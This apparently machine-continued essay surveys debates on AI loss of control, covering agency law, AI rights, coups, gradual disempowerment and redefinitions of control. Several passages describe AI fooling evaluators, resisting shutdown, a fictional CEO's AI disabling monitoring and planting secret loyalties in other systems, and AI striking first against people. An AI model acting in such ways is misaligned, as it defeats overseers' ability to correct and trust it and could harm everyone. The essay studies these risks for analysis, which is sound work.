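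Pope and Belrose point out that developers can choose everything a system reads or sees. They can put it in the same situation thousands of times and reset its memory each time. An employer can't do this with a job applicant. If a system would steal in 1 percent of the situations where it could, 500 independent tests would have a 99.3 percent chance of catching it stealing at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), provided it didn't recognize them as tests.

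Developers can also change the system directly. They train it by *gradient descent*, which makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the network, each intended to improve its score. Parents can only shape a child's brain from outside, through rewards, punishments and good examples. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI system were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan, because the parts of the network involved in planning it could be used to improve the score instead.

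This argument works only if the plan doesn't raise the system's training score. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks objects that training rewards answers that look good to evaluators. A system that can fool them may score higher than an honest one. If it does, gradient descent would strengthen the deception.

Being able to read every number in a network also doesn't mean understanding it. Byrnes thinks it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana". In the warehouse, this would be like having a camera on every shelf without knowing which movements were thefts.

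Pope and Belrose don't count jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, as evidence against them. They regard a jailbreak as a method of control that belongs to the user. This is reasonable if the question is whether *somebody* controls the model, but it doesn't help a developer who has promised a government that the model won't assist terrorists. (Pope himself worries that easily controlled AI could concentrate power in very few hands.)

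Byrnes's main objection is that the essay relies on evidence from language models, and the most powerful future AI may work differently. He expects it to be more like a brain and to keep learning as it works. Testing such a system thousands of times would reveal less, because it would start to change as soon as it was put to work. If it could also reach important new conclusions just by thinking, choosing what it saw would give developers less influence over it. If developers build systems like this, Byrnes wants Pope and Belrose to withdraw the essay and make a new argument.

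Belrose replied that their argument applies to any system whose network developers can adjust directly, not just to language models, and that developers could include continued learning in their experiments by letting the system learn in various environments and observing the results. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, added that a year spent studying someone's mind wouldn't become worthless when that person read the morning paper. Byrnes agreed about the newspaper but thought a better comparison was with someone whose values change over several years at work. An experiment can cover changes that take years only if developers are willing to wait, or can speed up the learning without changing the result.

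Today's agents fall between the two descriptions. They are built on language models, but developers also reward them for succeeding at long tasks. The evidence from 2023 still has some value, though less than if training had stayed the same.

Pope and Belrose also expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, accepts this if each generation can make the next one share its aims. He doesn't think it follows if people can only prevent each generation from causing a catastrophe while they use its work. People might manage that for several generations, then reach one whose work nobody could check and whose aims had been wrong from the start.

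Byrnes expects some people to build AI that badly wants a particular result, because they want the result themselves or because they think it unethical to make a mind that only obeys. Control could therefore be easy for a careful developer and still fail in a world with many developers, because some of them might choose not to use it.

### Limits outside the AI system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on what happens inside an AI system. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and they describe many ways to control it besides alignment and constant human supervision. They include automatic circuit breakers, which Gruetzemacher also recommends, and some other methods from computer security and engineering:

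- *Least privilege* means giving a system only the access that its task requires.
- *Fail-safes* leave a machine in a safe state when it breaks down.
- *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification.

In a follow-up from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They don't think it needs scientific breakthroughs. Harm happens when somebody deploys AI, not when a developer improves it in a laboratory, so companies and regulators have many opportunities to intervene between the two.

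Suppose the warehouse owner gives an AI system the job of buying stock and tells her bank to refuse any payment that would take the day's total above $10,000. The bank will refuse a payment of $50,000 however intelligent the system becomes. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor aren't very worried about AI that improves itself. A system can redesign its own software, but the bank's limit isn't part of that software.

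The system could still try to trick a bank employee or break into the bank's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also expect people to use AI to improve their own abilities, so the bank's defenses should improve too. Their confidence depends on these predictions as well as on the principle that limits should be external. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a reason to doubt that ordinary computer security will be enough.

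*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, rejects the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because it would be dangerous for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up. The two sides could support the same spending on security while giving very different estimates of P(L).

Owners also face commercial pressure to loosen the limits. An AI buyer with a $10,000 limit is safer than one without, but it can't buy a $50,000 bargain. If competitors raise their limits and make more money, the owner may raise hers. After several increases, she could be as dependent on her AI as the hypothetical port is on its AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as well as a prediction, which is fair. External limits work if people keep them, and the view gives people reasons to do so, but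 a modeller still has to estimate whether they will.

In a 2026 paper with several colleagues, they continued this work by proposing to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). The difference matters a good deal for control. Two agents might each get 90 percent of orders right, but one always fails on orders from abroad while the other fails at random. The first is much easier to manage because the owner can give orders from abroad to a person, whereas with the second she has to check every order.

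### Where the legal analogy breaks down

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, has dealt with dishonest managers for centuries. Noam Kolt, a law professor, asks how much of it would work for AI. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are acceptable, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may hire other agents to help.

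Agency law answers some of these questions. An agent normally can't appoint a subagent unless it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or it can't reach the principal in an emergency. A programmer could write a similar rule for AI. But Kolt (2026) writes in *Governing AI Agents* that the three main methods of managing human agents may not work well for artificial ones.

He starts with incentives. A company can pay its chief executive in shares so that she gets richer when the shareholders do, but an AI agent may not care about money. Developers could try to make it care, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. An agent with its own bank account has a reason to divert stock. Many failures also come from incompetence, and a bonus won't help an agent that doesn't understand the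 task.

Human agents are also hard to monitor, since principals often hire them for skills the principals lack. AI agents add to the difficulty by working faster and at larger scale. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person can check 200 at random, the chance of catching any one bad decision is 2 percent. At that rate, the penalty in the warehouse calculation would have to rise from 150 to more than 4,900 to deter theft. Other AI systems could do the checking, but detecting a problem doesn't stop it, and Kolt warns that these systems may have the same faults as the agents they watch and that people may trust the combination too much.

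That leaves enforcement. A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue him or ruin his reputation, but an AI agent may not care about any of these. Dismissal still works if the owner can switch the agent off, but this could be very damaging when a hospital or power grid depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. Giving AI a desire for freedom would let the threat of confinement deter it, but would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

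Kolt's argument is strongest against the idea that a court could treat an AI agent like an employee. It is weaker against penalties for the company that makes or uses the agent, because companies do care about money and reputation. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, goes further and argues that machines have only the values people give them, so policy should concentrate on the laws and prices that influence their owners. Even if machines can acquire goals that nobody chose, their owners still decide whether to deploy them.

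Liability works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can save $2 billion by skipping a safety measure, but skipping it adds a 1 percent chance of $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it profits by skipping the measure. A regulator could require insurance or inspect the company beforehand. There would be no court to award damages after an existential catastrophe.

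Much of the existing system therefore carries over for everyday failures, and Kolt proposes building on it with rules that make AI agents more visible and assign liability for the harm they do. The difficulties grow as the possible losses get larger and the agents more powerful, and those are the cases that matter most in a model of existential risk.

### An AI's problem with its successors

A powerful AI system might have a principal-agent problem of its own. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans models how the paperclip maker might take over the world's resources. He uses a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker and nobody enforces contracts.

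The AI can spend resources to become stronger, and it will do so until the next step uses more than it brings in. Suppose people own 100 units, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and becoming stronger than a fraction *y* of them uses 40*y*² units. The AI's net gain is 100*y* − 40*y*², which keeps rising until it has taken everything, leaving it with 60 units. If the same strength uses 100*y*² units instead, the AI does best by stopping halfway, where it takes 50 units and has 25 left. Making power require more resources could therefore protect half the population without changing the AI's goal.

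Gans then asks how the AI would become stronger. He assumes that it must create a second AI that specializes in gaining power, just as companies hire specialists. The creator of an AI faces a control problem under three conditions:

1. The new AI has different interests from its creator.
2. It wants more resources than its creator, and everyone no stronger than its creator, can provide.
3. It is more powerful than its creator.

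These conditions make the paperclip AI dangerous to people, and a specialist in gaining power would meet them too. It would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. If the paperclip AI understands this, it won't switch the specialist on, and people are safe from both.

This ingenious argument corrects the common assumption that any clever AI would immediately build a cleverer one, but it depends on the first condition. An AI that knew how to give its successor exactly the same goal could switch it on safely, because the two would have no conflict. An AI that improved itself without creating a separate agent would also avoid the conflict, though Gans's assumptions rule this out. People would then be worst off if AI solved the alignment problem for its own purposes before people had solved it for theirs. Gans claims only that his argument limits the ways a catastrophe could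 happen.

He also doubts that the usual tools for managing agents could control a superintelligence, because they work imperfectly even on people and can't eliminate large risks. In his model, protection comes from the AI's own caution, and people contribute nothing to it.

### Giving AI something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, propose changing the AI's incentives by giving it legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that advanced AI systems and people could each have a reason to attack first. People can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, so the AI has little to gain from waiting. People know this, so they have a reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, so that both sides could profit from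 long-term trade.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. If both sides keep the peace, each gets 3 a year. If one attacks by surprise, it gets 4 that year, and both get 1 in every later year because trade has collapsed. If the relationship lasts only one year, attacking is better. But if there is a chance *d* each year that it will continue for another, the total expected value is 3/(1 − *d*) for peace and 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*) for attacking, so peace is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more.

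Rights matter here because they make the future payments believable. An AI that expects its owner to confiscate its earnings has no reason to wait for them. Property also gives the AI something a court can take away, which solves part of Kolt's problem with penalties. But property brings back Oliver's objection, because an AI that wants to build up its own wealth has a reason to cheat the people it works for. Salib and Goldstein would be accepting more small conflicts to make a large one less likely.

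The result also depends on what the AI could do without people. Suppose that after a successful attack it could run the factories itself and get 3.5 a year instead of 1. Attacking would then be better than peace however long the relationship was likely to last. People would need to keep producing something that the AI couldn't get more easily by taking over, or retain enough power to make an attack damaging to the AI. Human workers might produce something like that for some years, but no longer do so as AI improved.

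This proposal would affect a risk model differently from monitoring and shutdown switches. An AI with enforceable rights is harder for people to direct or stop, so the rights might raise P(L) even if they worked as intended. They would help by lowering P(X | L), because an AI that people no longer controlled would still have a reason to leave people alone.

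## The case that controlled AI can still cause catastrophe

Salib and Goldstein hope that AI outside human control might still leave people alone. Conversely, AI that people control perfectly could help some of them kill or permanently subjugate the rest. Those who stress this danger can agree that losing control would be terrible, but they claim that P(X | not L), the chance of catastrophe while people keep control, is high enough that loss of control may not account for most of the risk.

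### Misuse and war

*Misuse* means deliberately causing serious harm with AI that does what its users ask. It becomes a catastrophe only if somebody wants to do enormous harm, the AI is capable enough to help, and other people's defenses fail.

Biological weapons show how AI could change the second condition. Most people cannot make them, because doing so takes laboratory skill and equipment as well as knowledge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, cite two early studies in which people planning a mock biological attack did no better with a language model and the internet than with the internet alone. They also cite 2025 evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that models were becoming more useful for such work. They argue that AGI would be able to do this work almost by definition, because groups of very capable people already can.

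Even if the AI's obedience stays the same, the risk also depends on how many people have access to it. If each user has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance that at least one of them does is 0.01 percent with a thousand users and 63 percent with ten million.

In a war, governments would give the harmful orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention that militaries may build autonomous weapons because each fears that its opponents will. Two rival states might both let AI return fire within seconds, because waiting for a general's decision could mean losing. A false alarm could then start a war that neither government wanted, even though every system followed its orders. Either government could have given safer orders, but it would have been at a disadvantage if the other hadn't done the same.

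Few wars or attacks would be existential catastrophes, since survivors can usually rebuild. But the danger looks larger over a long period. In a reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues write that, over thousands of years, there are serious risks that states will cause extinction-level catastrophes.

The 2022 essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* objected that the Future Fund's 15 percent estimate leaves out misuse. Its author expects misuse to come before loss of alignment, because alignment becomes a problem mainly when AI produces answers too complicated for people to check. For example, people can already use an image generator to make fake pictures of famous people, but it can't plot against anyone.

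If *m* is the chance that misuse destroys humanity first, the chance of a later catastrophe from loss of control is (1 − *m*) × 15 percent. Misuse is the larger danger only if *m* is more than 13 percent. If *m* is 5 percent, loss of control accounts for about three quarters of the combined risk (14.25 of 19.25 percentage points). The order of the two dangers therefore matters little, and the argument depends mostly on the size of *m*. The essay doesn't estimate *m*, and many of its examples, such as election manipulation and a revenge attack on a former partner, are far from existential.

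The essay also claims that an AI system that refused to do harm even on a cunning adversary's orders would almost certainly not do harm by accident. A commenter replied that this reverses the requirements, because developers of such a system would have to both prevent it from doing harm of its own accord and stop bad people from directing it. They would therefore have to solve the control problem in order to solve misuse in this sense.

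### A seizure of power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse to take part in a coup. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They concentrate on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, military strategy and hacking, and they describe three ways it could help a small group seize power:

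- *Singular loyalty*: leaders replace people with AI systems that openly obey them and nobody else.
- *Secret loyalty*: AI systems appear to serve the public or the law but actually serve one person.
- *Exclusive access*: a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else, and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a takeover.

Singular loyalty could arise without anyone planning it. In one of Forethought's examples, a country under threat buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow illegal orders. They are still under human control, and the head of state has more control over them than he had over human soldiers.

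Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. How well this works depends on how much of the army a coup needs. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of selling systems with a secret loyalty, and that all the disloyal systems would work together. The table compares a single supplier with four that each provide a quarter of the army.

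| Share of the army a coup needs | Chance with one supplier | Chance with four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 10% | 34% |
| Half | 10% | 5% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 0.4% |

If a quarter of the army is enough, dividing the contract makes a successful coup more likely, because any one of four suppliers could provide the force. This worry is realistic, since Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Using several suppliers therefore helps most if the remaining systems would actively defend the government.

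The threat doesn't depend on whether researchers solve alignment. If they do, a developer could align AI with one person instead of with society. If they don't, somebody might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and later lose power to it.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by Alex Kastner (AI Futures Project, October 2025), tells the story of a fictional CEO who fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of his company's AI that refuses no requests and keeps no record of conversations. He persuades a few employees to give him extra permissions by pretending to investigate spies. His AI then switches off some of the monitoring and retrains the company's other systems to be secretly loyal to him. By the time the government sets up an oversight committee, each generation of AI is passing this loyalty on to the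 next. He ends up ruling through a president with no real power.

AI Futures Project staff put the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, provided that AI doesn't take over by itself. They think the figure would be higher if it included small groups. These are guesses, and the scenario requires one company to have a commanding lead and a CEO who wants power and decides to take it. It also requires that developers can give AI the goals they intend but can't easily check what goals it has.

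Kastner admits that these last two assumptions are in tension. A CEO who can't inspect his AI's goals can't be sure it is loyal to him, because an AI that serves him would look much the same as one that is using him. Kastner also thinks that a sufficiently worried government could prevent this kind of plot more easily than misalignment, for example by monitoring everyone at the company, including the CEO.

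People in the industry have long had this fear. In an email that came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described the organization's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

The dictatorship in Kastner's story is peaceful and prosperous, though he thinks a real one could involve brutal repression or genocide. Even the peaceful version would be an existential catastrophe if only the ruler could ever again make important decisions. Human dictators eventually die, but Forethought warns that AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals and pursue them far into the future.

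### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence even if no terrorist or ambitious CEO misuses AI. In *gradual disempowerment*, AI replaces people step by step until they have little say over the economy, culture or the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these systems serve people fairly well now partly because they can't function without human participation.

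In the United States, about 60 percent of national output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that badly harms its followers tends to disappear along with them. If AI systems created and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology that badly harmed people could still survive.

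Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live mainly on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. In a hypothetical country, the government has a revenue of 100, of which 80 comes from people's work. Its leaders would gain 5 by cancelling elections, but the resulting protests and strikes would cost a fifth of the 80, or 16, leaving them 11 worse off. If AI systems that all did what their owners asked came to bring in 95 of the 100, and people's work only 5, the same protests would cost 1 and the leaders would come out 4 ahead.

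Competition makes it hard for countries as well as companies to stop replacing people with AI, because a country that keeps human officers may fear one with faster machines. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more extreme one, AI outbids them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent either, because the harm comes from how the systems interact and from what their owners want them to do.

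Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out that people would notice what was happening to them, form movements and fight back. This is a fair criticism of any prediction that disempowerment will proceed smoothly, but a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would resist and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

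In a toy model, whether people keep their influence depends on when they start to resist losing it. Their influence today is 100, and competition takes away 3 points a year. Once people resist, they win back 5 percent of their remaining influence each year. If they start at 80, they win back 4 points in the first year and gradually recover. If they start at 60, gains and losses balance. If they wait until 50, they win back only 2.5 points in the first year, the decline gets faster each year, and they have no influence left about 37 years later. Jedlička could therefore be right about a society that resists early, and Kulveit and colleagues about one that resists late.

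Resisting gradual disempowerment has its own dangers, because people might prevent disempowerment but end up in a civil war. Jedlička thinks conflict over AI, including over what people expect it to become, could be among the most serious disruptions.

### Control strengthens whoever holds it

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment could reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people can't use AI to run a dictatorship if they can't get it to follow a plan. They don't think this tradeoff follows from the definition of alignment. A system that served only one company might disregard everyone else, but developers could in principle align AI with the interests of all humanity.

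The methods developers use to align a system also let other people redirect it. Any user can try a jailbreak. Anyone who can train a model further can weaken its safeguards, often cheaply. People who have the model itself can also alter its internal representations of ideas such as honesty. They include its developers, anyone who steals a copy and, if the developers publish it, the public. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, unless it has learned to refuse.

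Accepting correction has the same drawback. An AI that lets whoever is in charge change its goals will also let a coup leader change them after he takes power. Developers could instead train it to resist misuse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a very capable AI with that goal would usually succeed. But such an AI must be able to refuse orders from its own commanders, so if it wrongly concluded that a legitimate government was staging a coup, the government might be unable to correct it.

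The AI Futures Project's estimate gives a rough idea of how large this effect would have to be. Suppose AI has a 30 percent chance of taking over. A CEO can become dictator only in the remaining 70 percent of cases, so his chance is 1.4 to 14 percent and the combined risk is 31.4 to 44 percent. If better control reduces the chance of an AI takeover to 20 percent, the CEO's chance rises slightly, to 1.6 to 16 percent, but the combined risk falls to 21.6 to 36 percent.

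Better control would do more harm than good here only if it also made a CEO much more likely to succeed in the cases where AI doesn't take over. At the upper end of the range, his chance would have to rise from 20 percent to more than 30 percent. That could happen if a new method let one person command millions of AI workers with no one else involved. It is much less likely if the method requires several people to approve important orders.

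Some measures reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess systems before release, and making companies liable for harm. Other measures are harder to judge, such as publishing a powerful model. Publishing it gives more people, possibly including terrorists, the chance to misuse it, but keeping it secret concentrates power in a few people, who may include an ambitious CEO.

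### Postponing failure until AI is stronger

Control could also raise the risk by delaying failure. In "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" (2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so with it she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

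Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will have a serious safety failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

If all four claims are true, people shouldn't adopt these safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They expect a safety failure because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because preventing all harm takes far more precision than causing some. They note that hitting the innermost part of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Even if safety improves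 as fast as the danger grows, a brief lapse does more damage the later it comes.

One reader of the paper's abstract on an online forum asked whether Cappelen and colleagues were just assuming their conclusion. The first premise does assume a lot, but weakening it may not help much. Suppose AI would fail after five years without a safety measure, killing 100,000 people, and after ten years with it, killing 10 million. If only deaths from the first failure count, the measure is worthwhile only if it has a better than 99 percent chance of preventing the later failure altogether.

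The argument breaks more easily at the second premise, because developers may carry on after the first failure. The larger disaster could then happen anyway. Let *q* be the chance that the safety measure prevents the larger disaster, and *s* the chance that the smaller one shocks people into preventing it. The expected numbers of deaths are:

With the measure: (1 − *q*) × 10 million

Without it: 100,000 + (1 − *s*) × 10 million

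The measure saves lives whenever *q* is greater than *s* − 0.01, which is roughly when safety work is more likely than a small disaster to prevent the large one. If neither would prevent it, the measure is still worth having because it saves the first 100,000 people.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger but is obviously right. They reply that an early AI disaster, unlike the attack on the village, might lead people to take precautions against the next one. This is possible, but the argument then depends on people learning more from a disaster than from safety research.

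The second premise also fails once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. A later failure can't kill more people, and delaying it gives people extra years of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument applies only until AI might be able to cause it. They doubt that extinction is the maximum, because AI could also enslave and torture people.

Another reader objected that many safety advocates mainly want to pause AI development, which is more like asking the climber to come down. A pause wouldn't make AI more powerful before it failed, so the third premise doesn't cover it. Cappelen and colleagues could agree, since they say their argument might support bans on some research or restrictions on computer hardware. They also make an exception for safety measures that are like handles fixed to the cliff, which would help the climber go higher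 but let her catch herself as she fell.

The argument that controlled AI can still cause catastrophe is most useful as a warning about control methods that prevent small failures but not large ones. If monitoring stops every minor incident, developers may become confident enough to deploy much stronger systems that the monitoring can't handle.

### Whether these are losses of control after all

People who put control first can reply that laws against misuse, votes against a would-be dictator and taxes on AI companies only work if AI does what some human tells it, so none of them would work after an AI takeover. They can also argue that people who gradually lose power have lost control too, so gradual disempowerment is part of the danger they have been describing.

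The first part of the reply is right, and it is a good reason to prevent an AI takeover even if other catastrophes are more likely. But it shows only that people need control to have a good future. They could still use that control badly, or fail to agree on how to use it.

Commenters on *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* debated a choice between two worlds that separates the alignment problem from the political one. In the first, nobody knows how to align AI, but every government is committed to solving the problem together. In the second, politics is unchanged, but one person has a program that would align any AGI. One commenter preferred the second world because it already had the solution. The commenter who proposed the choice preferred the first, because the person with the program would still have to persuade companies racing to build AGI to use it.

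The second part of the reply is partly right about gradual disempowerment. If people hand over so many decisions that nobody can direct or stop the AI systems running the economy, they have passively lost control. The more extreme outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe fit this definition, and they write of a "gradual loss of control of our own civilization". But if a few owners or officials can still direct the systems, the AI remains under human control, even if everyone else has little influence. The same is true after a coup, when the dictator controls the AI, and in a war between two governments that each control their own AI weapons.

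A broader definition could include some of these cases, but it wouldn't change how likely they are. The table below uses invented figures and assumes a total risk of 20 percent, with 8 percentage points from AI takeover, 5 from gradual disempowerment, 4 from misuse and war, and 3 from seizures of power.

| What counts as loss of control | Points counted | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover only | 8 | 40% |
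| Also gradual disempowerment | 13 | 65% |
| Also seizures of power, because most people lose control | 16 | 80% |

The broadest definition raises loss of control from less than half of the risk to four fifths of it, without changing the risk itself or its remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual disempowerment as "gradual loss of control", but it recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Someone who used the broadest definition and worked only on keeping AI obedient might expect to remove 16 points of risk, but would remove at most 8.

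## The case that control is the wrong concept to model

In the last example, widening a definition doubled the share of risk attributed to loss of control, so the concept itself may be the problem. Some researchers would rather model something else, but they disagree about what. Their proposals include how society uses AI, people's ability to reach their goals, how whole organizations work, and groups that try to seize power.

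### Unstated assumptions about AI beyond control

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied what academic authors take for granted when they write about AI escaping human control. On September 27, 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and found 233 records on subjects such as AI and human extinction. Removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit left 81, each read by at least two of the three researchers. The researchers looked at how authors defined AI, linked it to existential risk, and dealt with time and probability, and at which economic, material and social conditions they discussed.

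Many authors described AI as a competitor to humanity and judged its progress by games and benchmarks, which test narrow skills. A considerable share relied on machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, often without explaining how that would happen. Probability estimates were very common and varied widely. One author argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while two others thought AI agents built on language models could help cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make authors look like experts who can calculate the future.

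Almost nobody discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centers, investment and regulation. One exception was Thorstad, who argued that growth in AI would run into physical limits and resource constraints. Leggett compared out-of-control AI to the corporate economy, which he thought was already better than any human at manipulating people. Bareis and colleagues concluded that most of these futures are "wishful worries" that policymakers shouldn't prioritize.

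They propose that readers of such work ask whether the author treats superhuman AI as inevitable, whether the argument takes account of who owns the infrastructure, and whether the author or the author's employer gains from the attention. They also want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how people and institutions use AI now. A modeller who took this advice might ask questions that can be answered, such as how many hospitals depend on one company's AI and how long they could run without it.

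But a conclusion can be true even if many of its defenders argue badly. Carlsmith's argument requires machines that make plans and understand what power would do for them, but they don't have to be conscious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 caused the same trouble whether or not they were conscious. Bareis and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate this debate, so their own sample may have missed some of the best arguments on either side.

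The date of the search also matters, because some work from 2025 does not treat AI as a lone machine in a closed world. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, published a few months after the search, is almost entirely about wages, taxes, culture and competition between states. Forethought's work on coups deals with military suppliers and the chain of command.

The complaint about missing conditions is still a good one. A shortage of chips could delay dangerous systems, and Froolow's model showed how much the order of events can matter. But a modeller could add chip supply to a model of control without removing control, and Bareis and colleagues don't offer a quantity that could replace control.

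### Control as the ability to reach goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, makes the more basic complaint that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues searched the AI literature, and then defense, aviation and nuclear power, for a usable definition of loss of control and found none that satisfied them. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date".

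Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set and achieve goals, meaning goals that are plausibly attainable and that people can achieve reliably. Goals that would come about anyway don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Luck doesn't count either, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning. A person, a company, a country or even an AI system can have control. Control also depends on the goal, so a company can control its costs but not its reputation.

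Most writers on AI risk ask whether people can control a machine. Chin and colleagues ask whether people can get what they want, with or without controlling any particular machine. They give four requirements:

- *Goal-setting*: people can choose goals, and replace them when circumstances change.
- *A working control loop*: people, or the systems they use, observe what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then observe again.
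- *Requisite variety*: they have enough different responses, and enough strength and speed, to deal with whatever gets in the way. The idea comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter but not with a blizzard lacks requisite variety. So does a powerful one that its owner never allows to run at full power.
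- *Aligned sub-goals*: the goals of each part of an organization serve the goals of the whole.

Suppose a distributor supplies a city's food shops and wants none of them to run out of basic foods. Every night the shops report their stock, planners decide what to send, and trucks deliver it. AI could interfere with goal-setting if the distributor signed a five-year contract for planning software that can only minimize costs. After a bad harvest it would be wiser to build up reserves, but nobody could change the software's goal. The control loop would fail if an AI system counted empty boxes as full, because the planners would make sensible decisions based on false information. Alignment would fail if an AI buyer rewarded only for reducing waste ordered so little fresh food that the shelves were bare by noon.

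A lack of requisite variety is easier to miss. Suppose the distributor's staff can check 200 urgent requests a day and normally receive 150, all from shops with real shortages. The shops then start using AI agents, which add 1,000 mistaken requests a day. If the staff can't tell which requests are real without checking, they will reach only about 26 of the 150 real shortages (150 × 200 ÷ 1,150).

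No AI has taken power here or resisted anyone, and each shop could switch off its agent at any time. People still control every AI system in the ordinary sense, but the distributor has lost control of the food supply. This illustrates Chin and colleagues' argument that people can lose control without AI gaining it.

Chin and colleagues also give two real examples. The payments company Klarna introduced an AI customer service assistant that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. But service got worse in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. In the second example, an experiment, people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. They then solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who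 had never had the assistant. Some of the difference could come from the sudden change, so the result doesn't prove that they had lost the skill for good.

Stricter control of AI can reduce control in this broader sense. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between alignment and variety, in which strict rules make the parts of an organization more predictable but less able to deal with surprises. If the distributor's AI needs a manager's approval for every change of route, people control the AI firmly. But when a storm closes 60 roads, the managers may not approve new routes fast enough to keep the shops open. A modeller who used control of the AI as a substitute for control of the food supply would then conclude that the rule had increased control of the food supply when it had reduced it.

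### Separating catastrophe from ordinary failure

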